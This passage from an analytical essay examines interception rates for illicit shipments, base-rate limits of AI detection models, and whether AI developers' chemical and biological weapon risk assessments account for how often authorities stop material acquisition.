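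Suppose 100 of a million shipments are illicit. A model flags 90 of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of the lawful ones, which is 9,999 shipments. Less than 1 percent of its flags are then correct. If officers have time to inspect only 1,000 flagged shipments, chosen at random, they find about nine illicit ones, so the interception rate is about 9 percent even though the model flags 90 percent of illicit shipments. For half the flags to be correct, the model would have to wrongly flag only about 1 in 11,000 lawful shipments.

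Developers of a detection model can choose whether to tolerate more false alarms or more missed cases. A post on the blog Towards Data Science describes a model for finding arms exporters. The model's developers preferred flagging lawful trade to missing illegal trade, and they trained it on one known exporter for every ten other companies. Illicit shipments are far rarer than that in real customs data, so a model that looks good in training may produce mostly false alarms at a port.

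Arnold cites a better-controlled experiment from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks. In its Project Hertha, AI improved the identification of new kinds of financial crime by 26 percent. Arnold doesn't specify whether this is a relative gain or a gain in percentage points. Applied to the earlier example, a relative gain would raise the interception rate from 20 to 25 percent and let about 150 of the 200 shipments through. A gain of 26 points would raise it to 46 percent and let 108 through. Either way, more shipments would get through than the 70 that did before AI. A model that recognises suspicious payments may also do much worse with cargo.

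Arnold seems to overstate the advantage evaders currently have. He argues that privacy laws stop banks in different countries from pooling their data, while criminals can train AI on whatever they find. Evaders may have leaked files, but banks have the actual transactions and customs services have the actual declarations. His point that enforcement lags behind new technology is more convincing. North Korea began using cryptocurrency in 2016, and serious enforcement took several years to catch up. If the same happens with AI, the interception rate could fall for a few years even if the authorities eventually get the better tools.

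He also proposes that regulators require large banks to hire certified testers, who would use AI to try to get past the banks' screening. Like covert tests at a border, this would measure the detection rate, and testing both with and without AI would show how much AI changes it.

### Material controls in AI risk assessments

AI developers assess whether their models could help someone build a weapon. The danger depends partly on whether that person could get the materials, so one might expect these assessments to include an estimate of the share of illicit transfers that are caught.

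Anthropic's documents discuss materials mostly in general terms. In an article on biological risk, Anthropic says material barriers were once a "passive" defence against biological weapons, and suggests that cheaper and more standardised biotechnology may have lowered them. This is a reason to rely less on material controls, but it concerns how easy materials are to buy. How often authorities stop a purchase is a separate question, because they can closely watch a material even if it is cheap.

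Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out when its models need stronger protections, and relies on safeguards that the company runs itself. GovAI's outside analysis, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, lists the protections against chemical and biological weapons as classifiers, access controls and security controls. None of them depends on a customs officer or a DNA supplier stopping anyone. In an earlier plan, Anthropic (2026) described four layers of safeguards, each meant to catch misuse that had passed the previous ones. As with border checks, the layers' combined strength depends on whether they miss the same cases.

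The capability thresholds combine obtaining a weapon with making one. *CB Threat Models*, a web summary based on the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, describes the higher threshold as significant help for groups to "create/obtain and deploy" weapons worse than any past catastrophe. A model could cross that threshold by helping only with the science. According to the same summary, Mythos Preview had probably crossed the lower threshold, because it could save even experts substantial time. A test of how much research time a model saves can't measure whether it lowers the chance of being caught while buying materials.

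Anthropic's policy page gives no interception rate. Whether the company needs one depends on what it wants to claim. Suppose that AI doubles the chance that a group with the right materials can make a weapon, from 5 to 10 percent, and that every group gets its materials unless the authorities stop it:

| Interception rate | Chance of a weapon without AI | With AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 8% | 4 points |
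| 90% | 0.5% | 1% | 0.5 points |

AI doubles the risk in both rows, so a company can decide that a model needs stronger safeguards without knowing the interception rate. But the increase in the number of weapons is eight times as large in the first row, so a company that wants to state the total risk has to assume something about how often groups get their materials.

Anthropic has moved towards claims of the second kind. Its policy page says the Risk Reports it introduced in February 2026 "quantify risk" across its deployed models, and *CB Threat Models* rates catastrophic risk in the lower category as "very low but not negligible". The February 2026 Risk Report has a chapter on the production of known types of chemical and biological weapons, with sections on the threat, the models' capabilities and the company's mitigations. These weapons have the least data on interception. The closest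 thing to a measured rate is the 5 percent from the test orders for synthetic DNA, which covers only one control.

Giving the risk at a low and a high interception rate, as in the table, would be more informative than choosing one figure. The assessment should also allow for AI changing the rate. If AI lowers it from 30 to 20 percent, the share of shipments that get through rises from 70 to 80 percent, an increase of only a seventh. If AI lowers it from 95 to 85 percent, the share triples, from 5 to 15 percent. People who believe that material controls already stop nearly every shipment therefore have the most reason to check whether AI is weakening those controls.
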